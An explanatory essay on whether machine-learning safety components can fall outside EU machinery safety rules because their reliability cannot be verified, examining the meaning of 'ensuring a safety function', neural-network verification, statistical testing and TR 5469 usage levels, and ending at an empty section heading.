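# When machine-learning components fall outside safety rules because they cannot be verified

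## How safety rules decide which components they cover

Before a manufacturer sells a machine, a car or a medical device, product safety law requires it to assess the risks, reduce them, document the work and, for some products, have an independent body check it. Many of these rules cover a component only if it performs, or in some wordings "ensures", a safety function, which is a function meant to prevent or reduce a risk of harm, such as stopping a robot when a person comes near. Machine-learning components, which get their behaviour from training data instead of hand-written instructions, fit this wording badly because engineers often cannot show how reliably they work. On one reading of "ensures", this leads to an inversion, in which a component whose reliability cannot be shown falls outside the rule and faces lighter requirements than a simpler, more verifiable device with the same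 influence on the hazard.

SICK, a German sensor company, makes a 3D camera called safeVisionary2 that watches the area around a machine. SICK's operating instructions, *safeVisionary2* (2024), class the camera as protective equipment and state that it "may be used in safety functions". The camera also has a safety certification at performance level c, on a scale from a to e, according to Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety*.

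According to SICK's *Innovation on the move* (2025), the company's newer Visionary AI-Assist combines a different 3D camera, the Visionary-B Two, with a trained neural network that detects people. SICK's launch announcement, *VISIONARY A-ASSIST* (2025), describes it as an "on-site safety assistant" for tasks including collision avoidance and says customers can pre-program automatic stop commands. One trade site headlined its report *SICK Launches Rugged Visionary AI-Assist Safety Sensor*. But in its instructions for the Visionary-B Two, SICK (2023) prohibits using the camera "as a safety component" under machinery standards.

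Those instructions cover the camera hardware and are almost two years older than the AI product, so they don't settle what SICK would say about the combination. Nothing suggests a bad motive, since a company should tell its customers when it has not certified a camera for safety work. The two cameras also aren't direct competitors, because SICK rules out outdoor use for the certified one and built the AI product for wheel loaders and dump trucks. But if a machine builder connects the AI camera's stop command to a wheel loader's brakes, whether the loader stops for people depends on a camera whose maker has ruled out its use as a safety component. Whether anyone independent has to check that arrangement may depend on how the safety rules define the components they cover.

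### Scope rules and duties

A scope rule determines which things a manufacturer's duties apply to. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into what a law regulates, whom it regulates, and where and when it applies. The problem with machine learning concerns what the law regulates. The paper also describes how a definition can be over-inclusive, covering cases that need no regulation, or under-inclusive, missing cases that do. Under-inclusion is easy to overlook because the duties can be excellent even when nobody has to follow them.

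The word "ensure" has opposite effects in a duty and in a scope rule when a manufacturer lacks evidence that a component works. If the duty is that "the manufacturer must ensure that the robot stops when a person enters," a manufacturer who cannot show that the robot stops has not met it, and the product should stay off the market. But if the scope rule is that "these duties apply to components that ensure that the robot stops," the same manufacturer can use its lack of evidence to argue that the duties never applied, which would remove the checks.

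In *Safe machines with*, Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues (2021), specialists at two German occupational safety bodies, considered a driverless transport vehicle that avoids collisions partly by adjusting its speed, using a machine-learning method that nobody can interpret and that keeps learning in use. They concluded that such a vehicle was not acceptable at the time under the EU's 2006 Machinery Directive, because proven methods could not assess its risks. The directive makes evidence of safety a duty for the machines it covers, so missing evidence leads to refusal. A component falls outside a rule for lack of evidence only when the rule's scope includes the demand for evidence.

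The terms "safety function" and "intended purpose" recur in such rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation that replaces the Machinery Directive, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, technical documents and sales material, so it depends heavily on what the provider chooses to write. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, explains that a system fulfils a safety function where its purpose, "as determined by the provider", is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property.

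Conformity assessment is the process of showing that a product meets the legal requirements. Manufacturers can often do this themselves. In a third-party assessment, an independent body checks the product before sale, which takes the manufacturer time and money and adds a second review of the evidence. Arguments about scope are often about whether this third-party check is required. The European Parliament's summary of the Machinery Regulation lists six categories that need one, two of which concern machine learning "ensuring safety functions".

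### A robot cell with five components

This section compares the rules using an imaginary factory cell that workers sometimes enter. The cell has one industrial robot arm, which is heavy and fast enough to injure anyone it hits. Five components can be fitted to the cell.

- Component A is a conventional light curtain, a row of light beams across the entrance. When a person breaks a beam, the robot stops.
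- Component B is a machine-learning camera system. Its maker sells it to stop the robot when a person enters.
- Component C is the same trained model as B, but its maker sells it as a "productivity" tool. It slows the robot near people and lets it run at full speed the rest of the time.
- Component D is a learned motion planner, which works out the path of the arm. Without it the robot cannot run at all.
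- Component E is a model that forecasts the cell's energy use.

Component A is the benchmark because engineers know how light curtains work and how they fail. Component B is close to systems already being researched. In Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, two German research institutes describe a prototype camera system that detects people with AI and is meant to outperform light barriers. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* sets out the steps in making a safety case for such a system, from writing safety requirements and collecting data to evaluating performance and mitigating failures.

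Component C does a real job, known in robot safety as speed and separation monitoring. A developer at Veo, writing in The Robot Report, describes a system that calculates how much distance a person needs from the robot, given what the robot is doing, where the people are and how long the system takes to react. Sensory Robotics, a start-up, sells a comparable function as a certified safety product. Its system slows the robot as a person approaches and stops it if the person gets too close, according to the company's announcement in Vision Systems Design, *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (2026). One company can therefore sell as protection what the maker of C sells as a way to increase throughput, even though a worker beside the robot has the same interest in the function working in both cases.

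Component D influences the hazard as directly as anything in the cell, since it decides where the arm goes, but nobody would naturally call it a safety device. Component E is included as a control. A scope rule that covered it would be too broad, because a bad energy forecast costs money but doesn't hurt anyone. The law firm DLA Piper makes a similar distinction. It says an AI feature that optimises energy consumption may not be safety-related if its failure only reduces efficiency, unlike one that detects dangerous overheating and triggers a shutdown.

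### The inversion as an argument

Laid out in steps, with component B as the example, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The rule applies to a component only if the component ensures a safety function.
2. A component ensures a safety function only if someone can show that it performs the function to the required level of confidence.
3. Nobody can show this for component B.
4. Component B nevertheless influences whether the robot injures people.
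5. So the rule does not apply to component B, although it influences the hazard and people know less about it than about component A, which the rule does cover.

Step 1 is a claim about what a law says, so anyone can check it against the law's wording. It is true of only some laws.

Step 2 depends on the meaning of "ensure" and is the weakest step in the argument. The word can describe an achievement, in which case an unproven component ensures nothing. It can also describe a job, as when guards "ensure security" at a concert even if someone climbs the fence. Nothing about machine learning requires the first reading. If a court adopts the second, the rule covers component B, because its job is to stop the robot, and the argument fails.

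Step 3 is a technical claim that holds for some learned components and fails for others. Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe one where it fails, an anomaly detector on an aluminium die-casting plant, and judge that established software methods can verify it. The detector uses a decision tree, a simple model whose logic people can follow, and it stops learning before it goes into service. A large neural network that processes camera images is much harder to verify.

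Step 4 is a factual claim about the particular cell. If a certified laser scanner stops the robot regardless of the camera's output, component B may have very little influence on the hazard, and exempting it may do no harm.

A component that falls outside one scope rule is not exempt from all safety law. The robot cell as a whole is still a machine, and EU law still requires its manufacturer to assess and reduce its risks. But the component itself usually no longer gets stricter treatment, above all an independent check. This loss matters most when the component's maker is least able to assess it alone.

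Schuett, citing earlier work by Scherer, noticed a similar inversion in definitions of AI. Some define AI as a system that achieves its goals, which makes success a condition of coverage. An autonomous car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians does not achieve its goals, so on a literal reading a law about AI would not cover it, although it is more dangerous than a car that works.

Legislators probably do not want components to fall outside safety rules because they cannot be verified. In the Machinery Regulation, EU lawmakers treated uncertainty as a reason for more scrutiny. When a category of machinery presents a serious inherent risk, "a degree of uncertainty" in the methods for assessing new technologies is a ground for placing it on the stricter of two lists. If that law does leave out components because they cannot be verified, the omission is therefore more likely an accident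 of wording than a policy.

### Three routes to the exemption

A component can fall outside a rule by accident, because the drafters had older machines in mind. The Machinery Regulation's definition of a safety component, for example, generally leaves out parts that a product needs in order to function. That makes sense for a saw, which cuts wood with or without its guard, but much less sense for a self-driving car. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) examines the car's layers of software, including perception, planning and control, and finds that virtually every part relevant to safety is also relevant to the car's overall functioning. The parts the car can do without, such as the entertainment system, are not relevant to safety. The definition would therefore cover almost nothing in the car. Component D in the robot cell has the same problem.

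Newly written rules can also be unclear about which components they cover. The Machinery Regulation singles out machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour", but Intertek (2025), a testing company, points out that the law gives no technical definition of the phrase. It might cover only models that keep learning after sale, or it might also cover the far more common models that adapt during training and are then frozen. The manufacturer of component B may therefore be unable to tell from the text whether the component is covered.

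Relabelling is deliberate when the provider knows that people will rely on the component for protection but describes it as something else to get lighter rules. The step from B to C shows that this could require changing only the brochure, not the model. Lawyers call this creative compliance, which means satisfying the words of a rule while defeating its aim. It is difficult to prove from documents alone, because a disclaimer written to dodge a check can be word for word identical to one written to warn customers. The SICK instructions, for example, are consistent with complete good faith. Evidence of relabelling would have to come from elsewhere, such as internal emails or a sales team that demonstrates a tool described as a productivity aid by walking in front of the robot.

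The third route is to change the rule itself. It is the best documented of the three because lobbyists publish their demands. During the 2026 negotiations over the AI Act, the machinery manufacturers' association VDMA supported a revised definition of "safety component" because it would reduce the number of AI systems classed as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties. VDMA also asked lawmakers to exclude components necessary for the product to function, to match the Machinery Regulation. That exclusion would have created a strong argument for leaving out component D. *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), published by the trade union federation industriAll Europe, warned that any further narrowing risked "de facto deregulation" of systems that affect workers' safety.

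Manufacturers got part of what they wanted in the adopted definition. As artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the definition ties safety functions to intended purpose, but it still covers components whose failure endangers people or property and does not contain VDMA's extra exclusion. Euronews (2026) reported that manufacturers welcomed the lighter treatment of assistance and optimisation tools. VDMA had more success with its main demand. Lawmakers moved machinery to a different annex section of the AI Act, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes, and AI-specific safety requirements for machines will now come through the Machinery Regulation, according to IAPP's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*. The unions see a longer pattern that includes the 2023 negotiations on that Regulation, which industriAll Europe points out cut the categories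 needing third-party assessment from 25 to six. It also sees the influence of industry lobbying in the removal of an explicit reference to "high-risk machinery" during the same negotiations.

Manufacturers have a respectable argument for a narrower definition. Lawmakers justified the 2026 change by saying that the old definition was unclear and risked classing too many systems as high-risk, and a definition that covered component E would deserve that criticism. But a deliberate narrowing is much harder to correct afterwards than awkward wording or a relabelled product. A court can interpret awkward wording according to the legislature's purpose, or look past a brochure to what the machine does. Neither approach would bring component D under the rules if the legislature meant to exclude it.

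## What can be shown about a machine-learning component

The inversion arises only if nobody can show that a component works as required. Verifying a component means showing, by proof, analysis or testing, that it meets a stated requirement to a stated level of confidence. Engineers can do this for the light curtain in the robot cell, and their method helps explain why the machine-learning camera is harder to verify.

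### Why engineers can verify a light curtain

A light curtain has a short written specification. It might require the device to switch off its output within 20 milliseconds when an opaque rod 30 millimetres thick blocks the beams. A tester can push the rod through at every height and time the response.

Engineers also know how the parts fail. A light source dims, a wire breaks or the contacts of a relay weld together. A good design makes most of these faults stop the robot, and a self-test catches many of the others. For the dangerous faults that remain, engineers look up how often each kind of part fails in records from thousands of similar parts, and combine the rates. This lets them estimate how often a light curtain will fail dangerously without observing one for thousands of years. If the relay fails dangerously twice in 100 million hours and the electronics three times, the device fails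 dangerously about five times in that time.

Software doesn't wear out, so this arithmetic doesn't work for programming mistakes. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is an international technical report on AI in functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems and other protective measures working correctly. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2024) reissued it unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence*. The technical report explains that as software took over safety functions, engineers shifted their attention from random hardware failures to systematic failures, which come from errors in design and development. Engineers limit systematic failures by writing down what the software must do and checking the program against each requirement.

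Mattiuzzo and colleagues describe a camera system in which conventional software combines images from three sensors into a 3D picture of a danger zone and stops the machine when an object enters. They judge that proven methods can assess even this fairly complex system. It detects objects of any kind, which is a matter of geometry, so nobody has to define what a person looks like.

### What changes when the component learns

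Component B has to recognise people even when they crouch, carry boxes or stand half hidden behind pallets, and nobody can write down every pattern of pixels that shows a person. The developer supplies examples instead, and TR 5469 notes that the choice of training data replaces the formal specification. A checker therefore has no list of individual requirements to trace through the model. Adding examples to fix one weakness can also disturb behaviour that was fine before.

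A learned component may also receive inputs unlike its training data, for example when the lighting changes or a technician replaces the camera with a newer one. The relationship between input and correct output can change too. In an example from TR 5469, a model uses images to determine how close a worker may safely come to a machine. If someone then increases the machine's speed, the images look the same, but the distance the model learned is too short.

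Failures with a common cause are another difficulty. Suppose the camera misses a person in one frame out of ten, and the system fails only if the camera misses the person in five frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the system fails once in 100,000 times. But if the cause is a reflective coat that the model never saw in training, the camera misses the person in all five frames, and the failure rate may be close to one in ten. A second camera running the same model wouldn't help much, because both would probably miss the person.

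A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, but its failures look random because it is used in such varied situations. Mattiuzzo and colleagues argue that the old division between random hardware faults and systematic software faults no longer works for most machine-learning methods.

### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification of a neural network proves that its outputs stay within stated bounds for all of the infinitely many inputs in a defined region, whereas testing checks inputs individually.

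Many tools do this by calculating the range of values each unit in the network can output, given the ranges of its inputs. For example, if a unit computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.2, its output must lie between 0.6 and 1.1. If the robot stops whenever the output exceeds 0.5, the tool has proved that it stops for every input in those ranges. In a large network, the calculated ranges often become too wide to prove anything, so the tool splits the input ranges into smaller pieces and tries again, which can take a very long time.

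*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning tool in this annual competition solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving that a network had a given property or by finding an input that breaks it. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 138 million. The largest network was the same size the year before, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), though the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24.

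Some of these results contradict any general claim that neural networks are unverifiable. One set of problems, ACAS Xu, uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs describing the state of the aircraft. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 within a limit of about two minutes per problem, proving 139 properties and finding violations of the other 47. Another set checks safety properties of small control networks over their whole range of operation, not just around selected examples, and three tools settled all 12 of its problems. In both sets, a few numbers describe the situation, so engineers can write the requirement as a formula.

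Camera images are much harder to specify. The usual property for an image network is local robustness, which means that its answer for a given photograph must not change if every pixel gets slightly lighter or darker. Ladner and colleagues describe six networks trained to make such proofs easier. One of them, which sorts small pictures into ten categories, classified 83.5% of test images correctly, but the verifier could prove the answer stable for only 66.0% when each pixel could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For changes of up to 8 steps, a network trained for that larger range classified 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove the answer stable for 35.5%.

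The regions in these proofs are also tiny compared with the changes that occur in a factory. One set of problems about indoor robots covers camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. The competition's closest match to component B is an object detector that must keep finding the same object while the image changes slightly. To make the problem manageable, its designers replaced the main part of the network with a much smaller one and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making object detectors more robust, concludes that formal verification does not yet work for large detection models.

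Many of the proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In 2025 the organisers found that the same input could break a property on one computer and satisfy it on another. A manufacturer relying on a proof would therefore need to know that the proof holds on the hardware it sells.

### What AI-written proofs add

AI is making the mathematical work easier. A two-person team used the AI coding tool Claude Code to build vibecheck, the verifier that came second in the 2026 competition, in two months. It scored 2,279 points against the winner's 2,344 and had no incorrect results in the main track. AI systems can also write long proofs in a form that a small, trusted program checks step by step. Such proofs are useful because verifiers contain bugs. One established tool gave 94 answers in the main track that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues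 want future competitions to require a proof for each property that a tool reports as verified. It then wouldn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote the verifier.

But a proof for component B would have to establish something like "for every image that contains a person, the output is 'stop'". The proof checker would need a mathematical definition of the images that contain a person. No such definition exists, which is one reason to train a network instead.

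Researchers have tried to get around this by using a second network to define the images. In one set of competition problems, a generator produces pictures of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the tools must show that another network reads the distance correctly. The two best tools settled 20 of the 21 problems, on networks of up to 68 million parameters. Reading the distance correctly is a more meaningful property than tolerating small changes in brightness. But the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so somebody still has to show that those pictures match what a real camera records, which no proof about the networks can do.

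### Counting failures

Statistical testing can be done without a pixel-level definition of a person, provided someone can look at each trial and say whether the robot should have stopped.

Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean run is good evidence that the true failure probability is below p. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

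n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. This is the rule of three. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) applies it to a learned detector that uses lidar, a laser distance sensor, and treats the result as a minimum, since any failure pushes the number up.

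To show that component B misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000, its maker needs about 3,000 trials without a miss. If the camera misses one person, the maker needs about 4,700 trials in total. By the same arithmetic, showing that a component meets a limit of 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours takes 30 million failure-free hours, or about 3,400 years.

Limits this strict are common in industry. IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety, sets four safety integrity levels (SILs). It defines them by failures per demand for functions needed at most once a year, and by failures per hour for those needed more often or continuously. The table gives both ranges for each level and the amount of failure-free testing that would show a component meets the looser end of each range.

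| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean trials needed | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 3,400 years |
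| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 34,000 years |

Makers of conventional devices don't run 3,400-year tests either. They calculate the hardware failure rate from the parts, and for software the standard prescribes careful development methods instead of a measured failure rate. Learned components have to rely more on testing because these alternatives are weaker for them.

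The 3/n calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- **The trials are independent.** A camera taking 30 frames a second records 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but if they all show the same worker in the same coat, they amount to something closer to one trial than to 3,000.
- **The trials resemble real use.** *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that existing test cases often don't follow the distribution of situations a system meets in operation. A test without night shifts says little about night shifts.
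- **Nothing changes.** If the developer retrains the model, strictly speaking the count goes back to zero. A change in the factory can have the same effect.
- **The tester notices every failure.** If the person labelling the images overlooks the same half-hidden worker as the camera, the trial counts as a success.

A manufacturer also needs a component much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A component with half the permitted failure probability has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3/p trials without a failure. One with a tenth of the permitted probability would pass about 74% of the time. Tests that allow a few failures pass good components more often but need more trials.

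There are ways to shorten the wait. A thousand identical cells could collect 30 million hours in under three and a half years, but the maker would have the evidence only after selling the cells. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a review of methods for autonomous vehicles, notes that prior knowledge about a system may help reduce the very large mileage that testing alone requires. Simulation is faster still. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes 10,000 simulated scenarios in which a robot arm used a learned motion planner, much like component D, inside a protective software envelope. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had been independent and free of failures, they would have shown only that the failure probability per scenario was below about 3 in 10,000, and only in simulation.

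### Evidence from the development process

When neither proof nor testing is enough, a developer can show how carefully it built the component. TR 5469 sets out questions for checking this. Does the data include every dangerous scenario the risk assessment found? Is there enough test data, and does it cover the reasonable variations of each scenario? Do the results stay stable when the input varies in ways a human would consider unimportant?

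Good answers make a bad component less likely. They also reveal some failures that an average score would hide, such as when a detector does well overall but was trained on almost no examples of people crouching. But they can't quantify the remaining risk, and according to the report, even well-designed data doesn't guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

Conventional safety software relies heavily on process evidence, so such evidence isn't inherently weak. But engineers have decades of experience of which working methods produce reliable conventional software, and much less experience with machine learning. Mattiuzzo and colleagues make a similar point about structured safety arguments, which nuclear and aerospace engineers have long used. These arguments can provide strong circumstantial evidence, but someone first has to show that the criteria behind them are complete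 and reliable. The same condition will apply to Fraunhofer IKS's prototype safety case for person detection, described earlier.

### How current documents grade AI

TR 5469 classifies AI by how far known methods can deal with the technology and, separately, by what the AI does in the system. It is non-binding guidance.

The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I covers AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce risk as much as necessary. Class III covers AI for which no known methods achieve that reduction. According to the report, most deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III.

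The usage levels run from A1 to D. Applied to the robot cell, they might look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automated decisions in a safety-related system | Component B, the camera that stops the robot |
| A2 | Works in such a system without making those decisions, for example in diagnostics | None |
| B1, B2 | Helps develop the safety-related system, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions in the resulting function | None |
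| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Component D, the motion planner, if a separate device protects workers |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and, thanks to sufficient separation, cannot affect it | Component E, the energy forecaster |

According to the report, no adequate set of methods is known for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. A component that nobody can verify therefore falls in the strictest part of the grid rather than outside the safety rules. The report's definition of a safety function, taken from IEC 61508, helps keep such a component within the rules because it depends on what the function "is intended to achieve", whether or not it succeeds.

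Assigning a usage level still takes judgment. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a learned model that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels. The paper places the model at level D because an independent emergency shutdown protects the ship. But level C seems to fit better, because the forecasts are meant to help operators act before the shutdown is needed, and TR 5469's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. The choice matters because existing risk-reduction methods are enough for any class of AI at level D, and this model may keep learning in use.

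A successor that sets requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in development. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for part 1, says that developers should use these requirements together with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will contain guidance, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. The comment period for the committee draft of part 3, which covers examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's entry, *Artificial intelligence*. In October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development and found no finished standard on the subject.

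For machinery, ISO (2021) published a short technical report, ISO/TR 22100-5, that sorts examples of machine learning by whether they have safety implications. Mattiuzzo and colleagues built a finer scale on this distinction. In case 0, the AI has no effect on safety. In case 1, proven methods can assess everything that affects safety. In case 2, proven methods cannot yet assess the AI, and the rest of the machine either reliably keeps the risk acceptable (2a) or does not (2b). Only case 2b conflicts with the Machinery Directive, and the driverless vehicle they rejected fell into it. To make the vehicle acceptable, they would want a recognised method for developing the software, a way to check its reliability, proof that the whole safety function reaches its required level, and a check after each round of learning that the machine stays within its risk limits.

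### Unverifiable at what threshold?

Whether anyone can verify component B depends on the requirement. If the network is small enough, a tool may be able to prove that small changes in brightness won't alter the component's answer on a set of stored images. The maker can also test whether the camera misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the people who enter a particular cell. At ten entries an hour over two eight-hour shifts a day, 3,000 entries take less than three weeks, though the maker would have to vary the people, clothing and lighting to make the trials close to independent.

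That result would not make the camera good enough to be the workers' only protection. With ten entries an hour, a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 means one missed person every 100 hours. Even the loosest hourly limit in the table, 1 failure in 100,000 hours, allows only one miss per million entries. Showing that the camera meets this limit takes about 3 million trials without a miss, and SIL 3 takes at least 300 million. No amount of testing can show that the camera detects every person in every situation.

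The third step of the inversion, that nobody can show component B works to the required level, is therefore true only for some requirements. A rule that depends on verifiability has to state the requirement, the permitted failure rate and the level of confidence. Otherwise a manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its camera detected every person in 3,000 trials and also tell the regulator that nobody can verify the camera.

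## What "ensuring a safety function" means in European machinery law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Two lists in its Annex I determine who checks a product before sale. For a product in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. For a product in Part B, the manufacturer can do the assessment alone only if it follows officially recognised "harmonised" standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. Manufacturers assess all other products themselves.

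Two entries in Part A cover machine learning. Point 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning "ensuring safety functions". Point 6 covers machines with embedded systems of that kind, though only the systems themselves need the outside check. So the first step of the inversion, that the rule applies only to components that ensure a safety function, is true of both entries. The second step, that an unproven component doesn't ensure one, depends on what "ensuring" means here. Eurogip (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Regulation became the main framework for AI with a safety function in a machine, so the answer now matters more.

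### From logic units to machine learning

The 2006 Machinery Directive already listed "logic units to ensure safety functions" among the products that needed a special assessment procedure, and the same words now appear in Part B of the Regulation's list. A logic unit is a controller that uses signals from devices such as light curtains and emergency stop buttons to determine whether the machine may run. The phrase identifies a kind of device by its function. A logic unit with a design fault is still that kind of device, so it would be odd to argue that the fault takes it off the list.

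The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) extended the phrase to software. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation on machinery products* (2021) added entries for "software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems" and for machinery embedding AI systems that ensure safety functions. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission described the additions once as AI systems that "fulfil" a safety function and once as AI "ensuring" safety functions. In a recital (a numbered explanation that precedes the articles of an EU law), it wrote of software that "performs" a safety function. Because the drafters switched between these three verbs, they probably didn't intend any one of them to require proof.

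The Commission also said it wanted an independent body to check these products because AI is opaque and depends on data, and because the market for AI-based safety software was so small that experience and data were lacking.

Before adopting the law in 2023, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, cut the categories with compulsory third-party assessment from 25 to six and moved the other 19 to Part B. They also took conventional safety software off the list and replaced "AI systems" with the wording about self-evolving behaviour. Part A consists of four entries from the old directive plus the AI ones, according to *Prévenir les risques liés aux machines* (2025), a presentation by INRS, the French research institute for occupational safety.

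The proposal defined a safety component as one that "serves to fulfil" a safety function, while the adopted text defines it as one "designed or intended to fulfil" that function. This change bears directly on the inversion. "Serves to fulfil" could just about mean that the component succeeds, but a component can be designed or intended to fulfil a function and still fail to do so.

### Three readings of "ensure"

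On a success reading, a component ensures a safety function only if it reliably provides the protection. On a purpose reading, someone must intend it to provide that protection. On a role reading, it only has to perform that role in the machine, well or badly. The table shows which of three components in the robot cell ensure a safety function on each reading, leaving aside for now whether their behaviour is self-evolving.

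| Reading | B, a camera sold to stop the robot | C, the same model sold for productivity | D, the learned motion planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Outside, unless someone can show that it is reliable enough | Outside, unless someone can show that it is reliable enough | Outside |
| Purpose | Covered | Depends on whose purpose counts | Outside, unless its designer means it to keep the arm away from people |
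| Role | Covered | Covered if the cell relies on the slowing to protect people | Covered only if the cell relies on its paths to protect people |

Under the success reading, a component ensures a safety function only if it works, whether or not anyone can prove that it does. But an authority deciding which procedure applies can judge only by the evidence, so in practice an unproven component would fall outside the safety rules.

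The biggest problem with the success reading is that it makes the procedure circular. Annex I determines which products go to a notified body, which checks whether they meet the safety requirements. If Annex I covered only components already shown to be reliable, a manufacturer would need the result of the assessment to know whether an assessment was required.

The definitions also conflict with reading "ensuring" as succeeding. A safety function is one that could increase a risk "if it fails", and a safety component is one whose "failure or malfunction" endangers people. Under both definitions, something can fail and still be a safety function or safety component. Annex II, an indicative list of safety components, also includes "software ensuring safety functions". If "ensuring" meant succeeding, a serious bug would stop the software from being a safety component, and its maker could claim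 that the requirements for safety components had never applied to it.

The purpose and role readings can give different answers for component C. Its maker sells it to increase throughput, but the definition includes the words "designed or intended", so the brochure alone doesn't settle the question. A system that slows a robot when people come near looks designed to protect them, though there can be an honest production reason for the slowing. Suppose a certified laser scanner stops the robot whenever someone gets too close. Slowing the arm beforehand makes the stop gentler on the gearbox, and if C misses someone, the scanner still stops the robot in time. Without the scanner, only the slowing protects the worker. The role reading gives different answers with and without the scanner, as it should, even though the brochure is the same.

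### The French and German versions

EU laws exist in 24 official languages. In *CILFIT* (1982), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that all language versions are equally authentic and that interpreting EU law involves comparing them. Under *Bouchereau* (1977), where versions diverge, the court looks to the purpose and general scheme of the rules. A manufacturer therefore can't rely solely on the language version that favors it.

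The French text of point 5, which the European Parliament reproduces in its French summary, uses the phrase "assurant des fonctions de sécurité". In French, "assurer une fonction" often just means to carry it out. Someone who "assure la fonction de trésorier" is acting as treasurer, whether or not they do the job well.

Engineers use the verb this way in UNM's *Guide pratique sur la notion d'IA* (2025), which French standards experts wrote to explain the Regulation's AI wording. Contributors include the labour ministry, INRS and companies such as Schneider Electric. In the section on functions that an AI system can "assurer", the first example is a machine that sorts blueberries by quality.

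In the same guide, the experts warn that, to their knowledge, no AI application yet makes it possible to "assurer une fonction de sécurité validée" (ensure a validated safety function) by proven methods. The demand for proof is in the word "validée", which the experts wouldn't have needed if "assurer" already meant proven success. The warning is still the best quotation for anyone defending the inversion, because a quick reader could take it to mean that no AI ensures a safety function, in which case points 5 and 6 would cover nothing. The experts then discuss a table saw with an AI camera that makes the blade drop out of the way when a hand comes close. They class this as a safety function because a malfunction would directly endanger the operator, even though they have just warned that nobody can validate such a system.

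The German version, as given in Metalltechnische Industrie's *Maschinen-Verordnung-Anhänge*, uses "gewährleisten", which is closer to "guarantee". This is the strongest support in the wording for the success reading. The European Union's *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2023/1230* (2025), a list of 26 corrections to the German text, fixes details as small as a missing prefix but leaves "gewährleisten" unchanged. That should not be given much weight, because the list also leaves an apparent slip in point 6, where the German has systems not placed on the market "unabhängig voneinander" (independently of one another) and the English has only "independently".

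So the French wording fits a component that only performs the safety function, the German suggests one that guarantees the result, and the English allows either reading. A court would therefore look to the purpose of the rule, which the recitals help to explain. According to Recital 54 of the European Union's Regulation, these systems are listed because they depend on data, are opaque and autonomous, and connect to other systems, all of which might make harm considerably more likely and more severe. A court that excluded a component because nobody can see how it works would be treating one of the reasons for the rule as a reason not to apply it. Recitals aren't binding, and the Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that they cannot justify departing from a law's provisions, but they can help a court choose between meanings that the words allow.

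### Uncertainty as a ground for stricter treatment

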